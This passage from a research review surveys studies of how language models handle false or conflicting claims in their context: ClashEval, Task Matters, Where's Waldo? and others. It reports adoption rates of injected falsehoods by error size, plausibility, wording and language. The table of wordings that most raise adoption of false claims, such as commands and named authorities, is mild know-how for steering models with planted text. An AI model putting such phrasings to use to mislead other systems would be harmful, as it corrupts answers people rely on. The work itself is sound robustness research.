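Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones almost twice as often, so a model can accept fewer false claims without accepting fewer true ones. This comparison is informative even though newer models have superseded all six and the rates depend on how many of the alterations were extreme.

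The models adopted altered values less often as the alterations grew larger. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's stored answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o adopted 45 mg when the passage gave that dose, but stayed with 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus adopted false values about 30% less often than GPT-4o.

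Models were also less likely to adopt the passage's claim when they were more confident in their stored answer, and this held in all six domains. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens when the model answered without the passage, which they could do only for models that expose these probabilities. The fitted lines had slopes from −0.1 to −0.45, meaning that adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in confidence.

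A claim's distance from the correct answer is an imperfect measure of its implausibility, as one of the paper's examples shows. The paper lists 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating, which would require a speed of about 200 metres per second. GPT-4o adopted an altered time about ten times as long, 8 minutes and 10 seconds. Real skaters take over twelve minutes, so the altered time was more plausible than the listed one, even though adopting it looks like a failure to reject a gross error.

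The method also leaves the rest of the passage mostly unchanged. A year moved by a century may clash with other dates in the same paragraph, so a model could reject it without drawing on its training. Jeripity Venkata uses this kind of inconsistency to explain a large gap between two older results. In one experiment, which swapped false names into existing passages, models kept their stored answers about 47% of the time. In another, a language model wrote fluent passages around the false claim, and models adopted the claim about 96% of the time.

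Newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models adopted almost every false answer in Jeripity Venkata's test, including absurd ones. One reason may be that a bare sentence has no surrounding text to clash with. Wu and colleagues measured in 2024 that models gave less weight to implausible claims, but these results suggest that this does not hold for every prompt or every newer model.

### Error size and prior knowledge

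Wu and colleagues plotted distance and confidence separately. Zhou, Wu and colleagues combined the size of the error with a measure of knowledge in *When to Trust Context* (2025), using questions from the same dataset. They sorted errors into four sizes: subtle (an offset of 20), mild (40), moderate (60) and blatant (100 or 200). For date questions, the offset is in years.

To measure a model's knowledge of a fact, they asked it the question 32 times without a passage, sampling each token with some randomness. They classed a fact as "highly known" if at least 85% of the answers were correct, "maybe known" if 30% to 85% were, "weakly known" if some but fewer than 30% were, and "unknown" if none were.

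For highly known facts, adoption fell rapidly as the error grew. For weakly known and unknown facts, it stayed above 70% even for the largest errors. This is partly what an ideal reader would do. Someone who has no idea when a census took place cannot tell that a date is 60 years too early, so even a large error can be plausible.

However, being unfamiliar with a subject doesn't justify accepting every false claim about it. One of the blatant errors dates a census in an Iranian village to 2106, and a reader who has never heard of the village can still tell that the date is in the future. Zhou and colleagues do not report impossible dates separately from distant but possible ones, so their results don't show how often models accept impossible dates.

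The table shows how often five models gave the correct answer despite a false passage. Each figure is based on about 60 questions, and the prompt included four worked examples.

| Model | Offset 20 | Offset 40 | Offset 60 | Offset 100 | Offset 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 8.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 23.3% | 25.0% |
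| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 31.0% | 38.3% | 57.0% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.7% | 31.7% | 38.3% | 55.0% | 63.5% |

Error size had a strong effect on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the other three models rarely recovered the right answer at any size. Lack of knowledge does not explain this. From memory alone, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5 each answered 48% of the questions correctly, about as many as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. When given a false passage, they answered only 10% and 16% correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered fewer questions correctly from memory, but its accuracy also fell with a false passage, from about 32% to 9%.

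### Errors that a model can repair

When a passage gives a dose of 300 mg instead of 30 mg, a reader may conclude that somebody typed an extra zero. A reader who corrects the error this way still relies on the passage, and may learn the right dose from it, rather than dismissing it and going back to memory.

Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.9 to a dose of 30 mg and 1 in 100,000 to a dose of 300 mg, and the source adds a stray zero to one number in every 1,000. The chance that the dose is 30 mg and the source added a zero is 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009. The chance that the dose is 300 mg and the source reported it correctly is about 0.00001. An added zero is therefore 90 times as likely. If these are the only two ways "300" could appear, reading it raises the reader's confidence in 30 mg, the correct dose, from 90% to about 99%. An experimenter who counts only how often readers adopt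 the false figure would record a rejection and miss this increase.

Results from Zhou and colleagues are slight evidence that models make such repairs. With the false passage, GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than it did from memory alone. Its score rose from 46.7% to 57.0% on questions with an offset of 100, and from 50.0% to 61.7% on those with an offset of 200. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved from 41.7% to 55.0% and from 50.0% to 63.5%. Ignoring the passage cannot explain these gains, because a model that ignored it would do no better than it does from memory. In date questions, at least, adding 100 or 200 years leaves the last two digits intact, so a model could recover 2006 from "2106". Other details in the passage may also have helped. Each gain is only six to eight questions, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

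*ClashEval* gives some clearer examples. When asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o answered "Kharkiv" from memory. When given a passage that had changed the correct answer, Simferopol, to "Simpsonsopolis", it answered "Simferopol". It did much the same with a tennis player whose surname the researchers had changed from Gumulya to "Bubbleyumya". In the olanzapine question, by contrast, it answered 20 mg when the passage gave 300, returning to its stored answer instead of correcting the figure to 30.

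The fall in adoption at large distances therefore reflects both discounting and repair, in unknown proportions. Repair probably doesn't account for all of it, since GPT-4o also rejected a dose multiplied by 0.4, which does not look like a typing error. Neither study compares a tenfold error with a ninefold one, which would help to separate discounting from repair because only the tenfold error can come from a misplaced decimal point.

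### Plausible and implausible contradictions

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, judged plausibility by whether a claim fits common sense rather than by numerical distance. If a model's stored answer is that debris from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, then a passage attributing them to the gravity of Mars is a plausible contradiction, and a passage attributing them to a dance party is implausible. The plausible contradictions came from existing datasets of questions on which real sources disagree. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones by editing real passages, and language models then checked that they were implausible.

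The researchers gave models the same contradictions in several tasks, including copying the sentence that answers a question, answering from the passage alone (document-only), and answering from memory while ignoring the passage (memory-only). The table gives the accuracy of five open models on the last two tasks, both multiple choice. The correct answer is the one given in the passage for the document-only task and the model's stored answer for the memory-only task.

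| Model | Document only: no contradiction | Document only: plausible | Document only: implausible | Memory only: no contradiction | Memory only: plausible | Memory only: implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 38.2% | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.8% | 48.9% | 55.1% | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 25.9% | 16.0% | 4.8% | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
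| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.8% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.4% | 70.2% | 41.6% | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |

In the memory-only tests, every model was less accurate when the passage contained a plausible contradiction than when it contained an implausible one. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, had an accuracy of 89.2% with no contradiction, 33.7% with a plausible one and 71.8% with an implausible one. A plausible falsehood changed most of its answers despite instructions to disregard the passage. Sun and colleagues also varied the force of the instructions for two of the open models, which changed the overall level of accuracy more than the pattern across conditions.

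Plausibility may not be the only cause, because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to remove any explanation from the passages it made implausible. Adding explanations to the plausible contradictions lowered the memory-only accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 25.7% to 4.1%, so the missing explanations could account for some of the difference between plausible and implausible passages. The plausible contradictions also come from real sources and may be true, so a sensible reader would give them some weight.

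In the document-only task, the effect of plausibility varied by model. Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B followed the implausible passages more accurately than the plausible ones. The other three open models did worse on them, and Qwen2.5 14B dropped by almost 29 points. The paper gives GPT-5.2's fall between no contradiction and an implausible one as about 31 points and calls it the largest in the study, but its own results show a fall of about 46 points for Qwen2.5 14B. (Comparisons between models are rough in any case, because each was tested on questions where it had a stable stored answer, from 177 questions for OLMo 2 7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2.)

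The results were different again for copying, where all five open models scored slightly or clearly higher with implausible passages than with passages that contradicted nothing, on the usual measure of overlap with the correct sentence. Qwen2.5 14B scored 81.2 with implausible passages and 78.4 with no contradiction. Sun and colleagues suggest that implausible passages may be less ambiguous because they differ so clearly from real-world facts.

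### Reproducing a claim and accepting it

A model can reproduce a claim without accepting it, just as a translator can correctly translate "The capital of Poland is London" into French without endorsing it. Here, accepting a claim means giving it as the answer to a question about the world, and reproducing it means stating it because the task requires it.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine open models reproduce information in their input in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They wrote facts about Czech and Slovak matters as triples of subject, relation and object. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real people, places or dates at random, and fictional versions with invented names. This gave 2,847 inputs of one to nine triples each. The models had to turn each input into fluent sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and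 Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, using only the information given.

The language model Kimi K3 scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its triples. For inputs that existed in all three versions, texts from the counterfactual versions scored 0.049 points lower than those from the factual versions, and texts from the fictional versions scored 0.030 points lower. These differences were statistically reliable but very small. Under the scoring guide, a single wrong detail lowers the score by one point, so if silent corrections alone caused the counterfactual difference, there would be roughly one corrected detail in every 20 texts.

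When one input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout corrected the year to 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative, however false it seemed, changed the average score by only −0.012, and nearly half of the texts stayed identical.

The size of the penalty depended on the judge. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts, the penalty was 0.177, more than three times as high. To choose between the judges, Kochelka and colleagues compared both with human scores on 108 texts that they had not used to tune the judges' instructions. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kimi K3's kappa was 0.711 and DeepSeek's was 0.350.

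Even the small penalty in Kimi's scores may partly come from how Kimi scores. In the human-scored samples, Kimi scored factual inputs 0.35 points higher than the humans did, but counterfactual inputs only 0.16 points higher. That 0.19-point difference is about four times the penalty, which makes the penalty hard to distinguish from zero. Simply subtracting the difference would be wrong, however, because the researchers included more low-scoring texts than usual in those samples.

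Sun and colleagues found a related problem with using GPT-4o as a judge. One passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. A model answered a question from that passage, as instructed, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. An evaluator that discounts implausible claims can therefore make a model look less faithful to the passage than it is.

### Do the results conflict?

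Wu and colleagues found that models gave clearly less weight to improbable claims, while Kochelka and colleagues found almost no such effect. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Wu and colleagues asked factual questions, such as the maximum dose of a drug, so the plausibility of the passage's answer was relevant. Kochelka and colleagues had models turn triples into sentences, which only requires restating the triples faithfully, whether or not they are plausible.

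The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Task Matters*, which tested the same models on the same claims in different tasks. Qwen2.5 14B copied implausible sentences just as well as it copied ordinary ones, but its accuracy at answering from the document fell by half when the document was implausible. The wording of the prompt can also change how much a model relies on the text within a single task. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 adopted fewer of the passages' answers when prompted to use "reasonable judgment" than when told to adhere strictly to the text. Its adoption also varied more steeply with its confidence under the "reasonable judgment" prompt.

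The text itself can also present a claim as something to report. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on false facts in 19 kinds of wording. Wording such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least effective at changing answers. The claim is equally implausible in every wording, so its plausibility cannot explain the difference.

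Other differences between the experiments could account for some of the gap. Multiple-choice questions include the model's stored answer as an option, while a list of triples does not. Kochelka and colleagues also used local facts that the models often didn't know, and a model is unlikely to correct a claim it can't recognise as false. When asked to label each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the smallest ones were close to the 33% expected from guessing.

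Ignorance is probably not the whole explanation, though. The large models scored 4.94 on inputs they had labelled factual and 4.92 on inputs they had labelled counterfactual, so they reproduced claims faithfully even when they classed them as false. The gap was bigger for the small models, at 3.88 against 3.44. But their labels were little better than guesses, and their texts often failed for another reason, such as being in the wrong language, which happened more often on inputs they had labelled counterfactual.

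*ClashEval* and *Task Matters* also used older models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, while Kochelka and colleagues mainly used models from 2025 and 2026, with reasoning features off or set low. Nobody has yet run the same recent models on the same claims in both kinds of task, so it is uncertain how much of the gap the task explains. But GPT-5.2's results in the memory-only task show that plausibility still affects at least one recent commercial model.

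### When discounting is the right response

When a task requires fidelity, a silent correction is an error even if the correction is true. Suppose a historian asks for a translation of a document that misdates a battle. If the model substitutes the correct year, the historian never learns that the document was wrong. Translating the date as written and adding a note would preserve the information, but in their experiment, Kochelka and colleagues asked for the sentence alone.

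When the task asks for the truth, discounting improbable claims helps only if the model can reliably judge what is improbable. A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its own answer is correct. In *ClashEval*, Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 73% to the answers it gave from memory, but only 23% of them were correct. GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy overall, at 68% against 47%, though on drug doses its confidence was 82% and its accuracy 58%. A model that rejects a surprising dose because it is confident in its own answer would often be keeping a wrong one.

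Wu and colleagues tested a simple rule that has the model answer with and without the passage, then keeps the answer it is more confident in. Models are generally more confident when they have a passage to read, so a second version of the rule ranks each confidence score against others of the same kind, with or without a passage, before comparing them. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the rate at which GPT-4o kept a wrong stored answer despite a correct passage, from 2.1% to 8.5%. For Llama 3, that rate rose from 2.1% to 18.8%, as one might expect from its overconfidence.

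Zhou and colleagues used debate for the same purpose. In the ordinary form, one copy of a model argues for the passage's answer, another argues for the stored answer, and a third decides. The passage's answer won more often in longer debates, especially when its error was small. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, accuracy fell from 46.7% after one round to 3.3% after five when the offset was 20, but only from 56.7% to 46.7% when it was 200. A small error leaves little to object to, so the passage is presumably easier to defend.

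Their own "self-reflective" version withholds the passage from the copy that argues against it. If the judge finds the passage unreasonable, the system gives the stored answer only if the model is at least 90% confident in it; otherwise it gives none. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on false passages from 42.3% to 54.5% but lowered it on correct ones from 99.3% to 94.7%.

Judging a claim by its plausibility alone won't catch a plausible error. The ideal reader from the first section is 90% confident in a dose of 30 mg and has a source that is reliable 95% of the time. This reader would reject 300 mg if its prior probability were 1 in 10,000, but would accept 45 mg, at odds of about 21 to 1, if its prior probability were 1 in 100. So adopting 45 mg, as GPT-4o did, isn't evidence of poor judgement, even though the answer was wrong and could have harmed a patient. Catching such an error takes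 more evidence, such as a second source. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each passage, GPT-4o's adoption of false answers fell from 58% to 38%, while its adoption of true corrections fell only from 90% to 87%.

Discounting implausible claims can also lead a model to distrust true reports of surprising events that happened after its training. *ClashEval* includes true corrections of wrong stored answers, but Wu and colleagues do not report whether models accepted large corrections less often than small ones. Their results therefore do not show whether the models that resist large errors resist large corrections just as strongly.

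## Wording, source and language of the injected text

The same false claim can appear in an encyclopedia, a forum post or a bedtime story, and in English or Bengali. An ideal reader would care about these differences only as far as they indicate the source's reliability, r in the earlier formula. A language model might also give more weight to text because it resembles the model's training data or because the model wrote it, whatever the claim. Testing this requires varying the form while holding the claim fixed, which is hard because changing the form usually changes something else too.

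### Coherent passages and word swaps

In an early and influential study, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of false passage. They first had each of eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, answer a question and write a short passage supporting its answer. For the first kind of false passage, they replaced the answer in the model's own passage with a random alternative, which produced sentences such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." For the second, ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting a false answer. One of these names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a royal palace there and a government website that lists the city as the capital.

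On questions from PopQA, the models tended to keep their stored answers after reading an edited passage, although they were instructed to answer from it. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 were especially likely to do so. After reading new passages, the models tended to give the injected answer instead. With two new passages, stored answers made up from 1.7% (Vicuna 7B) to 15.8% (PaLM 2) of all stored and injected answers. On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, they made up 2.6% to 44.9%.

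Xie and colleagues conclude that models readily accept contrary evidence if it is coherent. They infer coherence from how they made the passages and don't measure it with a metric such as perplexity. The two kinds of passage also differ in content. The edited one still mentions the Washington Monument, which is evidence for the stored answer, while the new one adds invented evidence for the false answer. The models may have responded to this evidence rather than to the quality of the prose. The results for the elaborate false passages in the 31-model replication described earlier are ambiguous in the same way.

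### Text written by a language model

ChatGPT wrote all of the new false passages, so the experiment is also a rough check on whether models favour their own writing. ChatGPT showed no sign of this on PopQA, where its stored answer had a share of 3.7%, well within the range of the other models. But on the yes-or-no questions, ChatGPT was clearly the most receptive to the passages, with a share of 2.6%, compared with 9.5% to 44.9% for the other seven models. This could reflect a preference for its own writing or a general readiness to change its answers to such questions. In a trial with 1,000 questions, models were equally receptive to passages by ChatGPT and by GPT-4.

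A further test gave each model one passage that supported its stored answer and one that contradicted it. Each model had written its own supporting passage, and ChatGPT had written all the contradicting ones. GPT-4 chose its stored answer in 65% of cases. ChatGPT, which had written both of its passages, did so in 43%, the lowest share of the eight models. A preference for one's own writing would produce this result, but Vicuna 7B chose its stored answer in only 46% of cases, although it had written only the supporting passage. The order of the passages mattered more for some models. Llama 2 7B chose its stored answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second.

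*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) examines what happens when a passage written by a language model conflicts with one from a search tool. Models tended to favor the machine-written passage, and the paper's measurements point to two possible reasons. The first is that machine-written passages resemble the question more closely. For Llama 2 13B, a standard index of word overlap was 0.19 for generated passages and 0.12 for retrieved ones on one set of questions, and 0.32 and 0.18 on another, although the passages were about the same length. The second is that retrieved passages are fragments of longer pages, so they can break off in the middle of a sentence or an argument. To study this separately, the paper compares generated passages that end naturally with others cut short, while keeping length and similarity nearly constant. Models may also prefer familiar prose, but that remains an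 inference because the paper measures relevance and completeness, not familiarity.

Relevance has a strong effect when a model can choose between passages. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B gave an irrelevant answer 92% of the time when it was given only an irrelevant passage, but only 2.6% of the time when the prompt also contained two relevant passages, one for each answer. *Where's Waldo?*, a 2026 study discussed below, cites Wan, Wallace and Klein's *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) for both this bias towards relevant sources and models' sensitivity to superficial properties of a document.

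### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

Short sentences allow tighter control than passages do. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du and colleagues took 3,462 facts from PopQA, paired each with a false alternative, and used templates to state the falsehood in 19 ways. They then asked two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Warsaw is the capital of Poland and whether London is. A model counted as adopting the claim only if it said no to Warsaw and yes to London, so a model that said yes to both did not count. They dropped any fact for which the model answered either question incorrectly without the false statement.

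Ten kinds of wording ranked significantly higher or lower than chance when their ranks were averaged over the 16 models that knew enough of the facts. The examples here are the paper's, changed to be about the Polish capital.

| Wording | Example | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Child-directed | Okay sweetie, so the capital of Poland is London. | Higher |
| Command | Remember that London is the capital of Poland. | Higher |
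| Formal | The sovereign capital of the Republic of Poland is London. | Higher |
| Named authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital of Poland is London. | Higher |
| Supposition | Suppose London is the capital of Poland. | Higher |
| Emotional appeal | Just accept the truth that London is the capital of Poland! | Higher |
| Weak certainty | The capital of Poland might be London. | Lower |
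| Another person's belief | My brother believes the capital of Poland is London. | Lower |
| Question | Isn't London the capital of Poland? | Lower |
| Counterfactual | If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of Poland. | Lower |

Familiarity of form is a poor explanation for this list. Sentences that open with "Okay sweetie" are presumably much rarer in training data than sentences with "might be", yet they changed more answers. The wording of social media posts, which must be common on the web, had no significant effect in either direction. (The study does not report perplexity or corpus counts for the sentences, so these judgements of rarity are guesses.)

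The results fit better with an explanation based on what each wording commits its speaker to. None of the four less effective wordings asserts that London is the capital, while most of the more effective ones assert it or tell the model to accept it. "Suppose" is an exception because it asserts nothing. But it calls for an answer within the supposition, so "London" is arguably a correct response.

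The effect of sources also fits the ideal reader. A named reference work raised adoption, a brother's opinion lowered it, and unattributed hearsay had no significant effect. A reader who assigned each source a different r would rank them similarly.

The statistical test compares average ranks, so it shows that some wordings consistently ranked above others but not by how much. The models were also fairly small (1 to 30 billion parameters) and came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. Within Gemma 3 and the post-trained Qwen3 models, the differences between groups of wordings appeared to grow with model size. If that trend continues, wording could matter more in larger models, even though the larger Llama and Gemma models adopted fewer false claims overall.

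### Entertainment news and hard news

Models might also distrust a whole genre of text. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four commercial and open models the text of genuine articles from GossipCop, a collection of mostly entertainment news. The models had to label each article real or fake without a search tool. This tests whether a model judges an article to be real, which may not match how often it would use the article's claims in an answer.

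Two of the four models mistook genuine articles for fake ones more often when the subject was entertainment. DeepSeek V3.2 labeled 17.5% of 1,421 genuine entertainment articles fake, compared with 7.4% of 379 genuine articles on politics, crime and similar subjects. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely labeled any genuine article fake and showed no meaningful difference between the genres.

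This gap may be reasonable. If a larger share of celebrity stories is false, a reader who has only the text should doubt them more, even though some genuine stories will then be doubted too. But two of the models have no gap, so this much doubt is avoidable.

To test whether the prose was responsible, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles in the style of hard news. DeepSeek's false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict from real to fake on seven articles and from fake to real on two, a split that chance could easily produce. The verdicts are also unstable. When Lai repeated the original prompt, with random sampling turned off, on 249 genuine articles that DeepSeek had called fake, DeepSeek called 94 of them real. The rewriting test can therefore rule out a large effect of style but not a modest one.

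The subject matter may raise doubts. In their stated reasons for a sample of 85 false alarms, the models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify in 29 cases, expressed distrust of entertainment journalism in 21, and did both in 6. Telling DeepSeek that it was an expert fact-checker of entertainment news corrected 77 of its 155 errors, with no detectable loss in its ability to spot fake stories. The same instruction corrected only 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 errors.

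### Two documents in different languages

In all of these experiments, the model's existing knowledge could have some effect on the result. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) largely removes that effect. It uses facts that editors had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but that were missing from the English article on the same subject. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, wrote matching questions in both languages and inserted a different version of each fact into the English article. For example, the Japanese article reports that TV Tokyo broadcast an interview, while the altered English article names Nippon TV. The model under test read both articles in random order and answered the question once in each language.

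The full set has about 12,000 questions. For each of eight models, Ki and colleagues kept only questions about events after the model's training cutoff that it answered wrongly in both languages without the articles. This left between 968 questions (GPT-5.5) and 5,129 (GPT-4o). A model's preference for one article therefore can't come from already knowing the answer. A model's wrong guess could still happen to match the altered article, but that would affect the comparison only if the guess changed with the language of the question.

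The models strongly favoured the article written in the language of the question. GPT-5.5 gave the Korean article's fact 93% of the time when asked in Korean, but only 17% of the time when asked the same questions in English with the same two articles. The average gap across models was 55.7 percentage points. The table shows each model's gap by language, and the last column shows the gap in favour of the English article when the researchers put the original fact in English and the altered one in the other language.

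| Model | French | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Bengali | Roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 52.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 25.3 | 56.4 | 51.6 | 81.1 | 47.3 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 70.9 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 69.2 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.2 | 61.9 | 51.4 | 32.2 | 59.7 | 50.1 |
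| Grok 4.3 | 55.4 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 56.1 |

The models' preference followed the question's language both in the main test, where GPT-5.6 Terra had altered only the English articles, and when the roles were swapped. A liking or dislike for altered text alone would not produce this result. The pattern also held in a trial of 100 questions that added four web pages to the two articles, with gaps of 44 to 68 points.

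These results count against the idea that a model gives more weight to text in the more familiar language. English dominates the training data of most of these models, and the English Wikipedia has about 90 times as many articles as the Bengali one. Yet when asked in Bengali, GPT-5.5 gave the Bengali article's version 88.5% of the time.

The size of the gap doesn't show that the models trust the matching article much more, because the prompt left them little room to report that the articles disagreed. It required a one-sentence answer and a citation of the single most relevant document. Suppose an ideal reader with no stored answer considers one source 95% reliable and another 94%. With n = 100 as before, the first source multiplies the odds of its answer by about 1,900 and the second by about 1,570. The reader is then only 55% confident in the first source's answer but will give it every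 time if forced to choose. A slight preference for the question's language could have a similarly large effect on the models' answers.

### Why the question's language matters

One possibility is that the models read the other language badly. Ki and colleagues tested this with the unaltered English articles, which did not contain the answer, so the model had to take it from the other article, whatever the language of the question. The five larger commercial and open models did this almost equally well in both directions, and GPT-5.5 answered 99.3% of the English questions whose answers appeared only in Bengali. The three 8-billion-parameter models did 12 to 18 points worse when the languages differed. Poor reading can therefore explain part of the gap in the small models but very little of it in GPT-5.5.

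Another possibility is that training data more typically has the question and the document in the same language. If so, a given answer should be easier to predict when the two languages match. The researchers measured the perplexity of fixed answers in the three small models, first with the question in the document's language and then in the other language. Only 6 of 30 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in one of those the answer was easier to predict when the languages differed.

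The paper also tested whether models cited an article more often when their internal representation of it was closer to that of the question, and whether length, order or local subject matter predicted the preference. The main text reports no significant associations, but the appendix marks a few as significant, including 5 of the 30 correlations with similarity. The samples were probably too small to exclude moderate effects. For example, Aya Expanse's gap on Korean material was 26 points smaller for culturally specific questions than for others, but the difference was not significant.

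The perplexity test measured how predictable the answer was, and the researchers did not relate that to the article the model chose on each question. The test therefore does not show whether models favour low-perplexity passages when sources disagree. A direct test would compare the perplexity of the two articles.

A second measure in the study is also hard to interpret. For the three small models, the researchers recorded the probability of the answer as worded in the non-English language. This probability fell when the question was in English, by 28 points for Bengali and 13 for French. But models normally answer English questions in English, so a Bengali answer would be improbable even if the model fully accepted the Bengali article. When both articles contained the same fact, the probability gap was still 8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 for Aya Expanse, which suggests that the language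 of the reply accounts for some of the gap.

Training can change the preference. Ki and colleagues fine-tuned the small models to give the original fact when asked in English, and the gap fell from about 60 points to under 5. But in that training set, the original fact was always in the non-English article. A model could have learned to always follow the non-English article, which would close the gap by replacing one fixed preference with another.

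### Familiar form, relevance and ease of reading

When a model follows one passage over another, at least three properties of the text could be responsible. The passage's wording may be more typical of the training data, it may look more like an answer to the question, or its answer may be easier to extract. Most of the designs above change these properties together. A fluent passage by ChatGPT is probably more predictable than a fragment of a web page, but it is also closer to the question and states its answer more plainly.

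*Where's Waldo?* goes furthest in separating these explanations, because it keeps the documents fixed and changes only the language of the question. That change doesn't affect how typical each article is of the training data, so an article's familiarity alone cannot explain why a model switches between articles. The test in which only one article contains the answer shows that the larger models can read both. Relevance is the most likely remaining explanation, if a shared language counts as a sign of relevance, although the familiarity of the combination of question and article could also explain the switch.

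An experiment in one language could separate the three more cleanly. It would use invented facts, and give the model two short passages with conflicting answers, assigned to the passages at random. A simple model of the choice is

log-odds of choosing passage A over passage B = a·F + b·R + c·E

where F, R and E are the differences between the passages in familiarity, relevance and ease of reading, and a, b and c are the weights to estimate. The experiment can estimate them only if F, R and E vary independently.

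The researchers could vary familiarity by rewriting one passage in rare but clear English, for instance without the word "the", while keeping every word it shares with the question. They would need to confirm the rarity with corpus counts as well as perplexity, since some odd forms barely raise perplexity. They could vary relevance by rewording the question and leaving both passages unchanged. If one passage contains "the film's director was" and the other contains "the picture was made by", the question could be "Who was the film's director?" or "Who made the picture?" They could measure ease of reading by showing the model each passage alone and recording how often it extracts the passage's answer.

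If familiarity drives the choice, the model should choose the ordinary passage under either wording of the question. If relevance drives it, the choice should switch when the wording changes. If ease of reading drives it, the preference should vanish for pairs of passages that the model reads equally well when given each one alone. The prompt should also allow the answer that the passages disagree, so that a slight preference doesn't look like a strong one.

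## Invented things and events after the training cutoff

A model has no stored answer about a newly invented city or an election held after its training data ends. An ideal reader without a stored answer would readily follow the text. Language models also tend to be more easily influenced by text about invented subjects than about real ones, as the susceptibility scores from Du and colleagues showed.

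Never having heard of something can be a reason to doubt it. A geographer who reads about the city of Norminsk may suspect that it doesn't exist, because she has heard of nearly all real cities. The same reasoning applies to news, except when an event is too recent to be in a model's training data. The model can only tell which events are that recent if it has the date right.

### Made-up entities and well-known fiction

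*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested how text about unreal things affects a model's judgments about real ones. The 2026 revision covers 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters and release dates from February 2024 to March 2025. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words.

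Each model first judged true statements, such as that Surat is in India, with nothing else in the prompt. It could answer true, false or neither. It then judged them again after a list of 100 other statements to be taken as true. Some lists were about made-up entities ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). Others contained statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean.

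A program generated the made-up names by imitating the letter sequences of real ones. The researchers then used databases and web searches to remove any that belonged to something real. They made a second set of names by imitating those in the fictional statements, in case the odd spelling of fantasy names had an effect of its own.

The main measure is the retraction rate:

retraction rate = (true statements accepted without the list but not with it) / (true statements accepted without the list)

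If a model accepts 800 of 1,000 true statements on its own, but only 400 of those after reading the list, its retraction rate is 50%. A statement counts as retracted if the model changes its answer to "false" or "neither". The table shows the median retraction rate across the models in two of the domains.

| Statements in the list | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up entities, spelled like real names | 51% | 49% |
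| Made-up entities, spelled like fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction | 27% | 34% |
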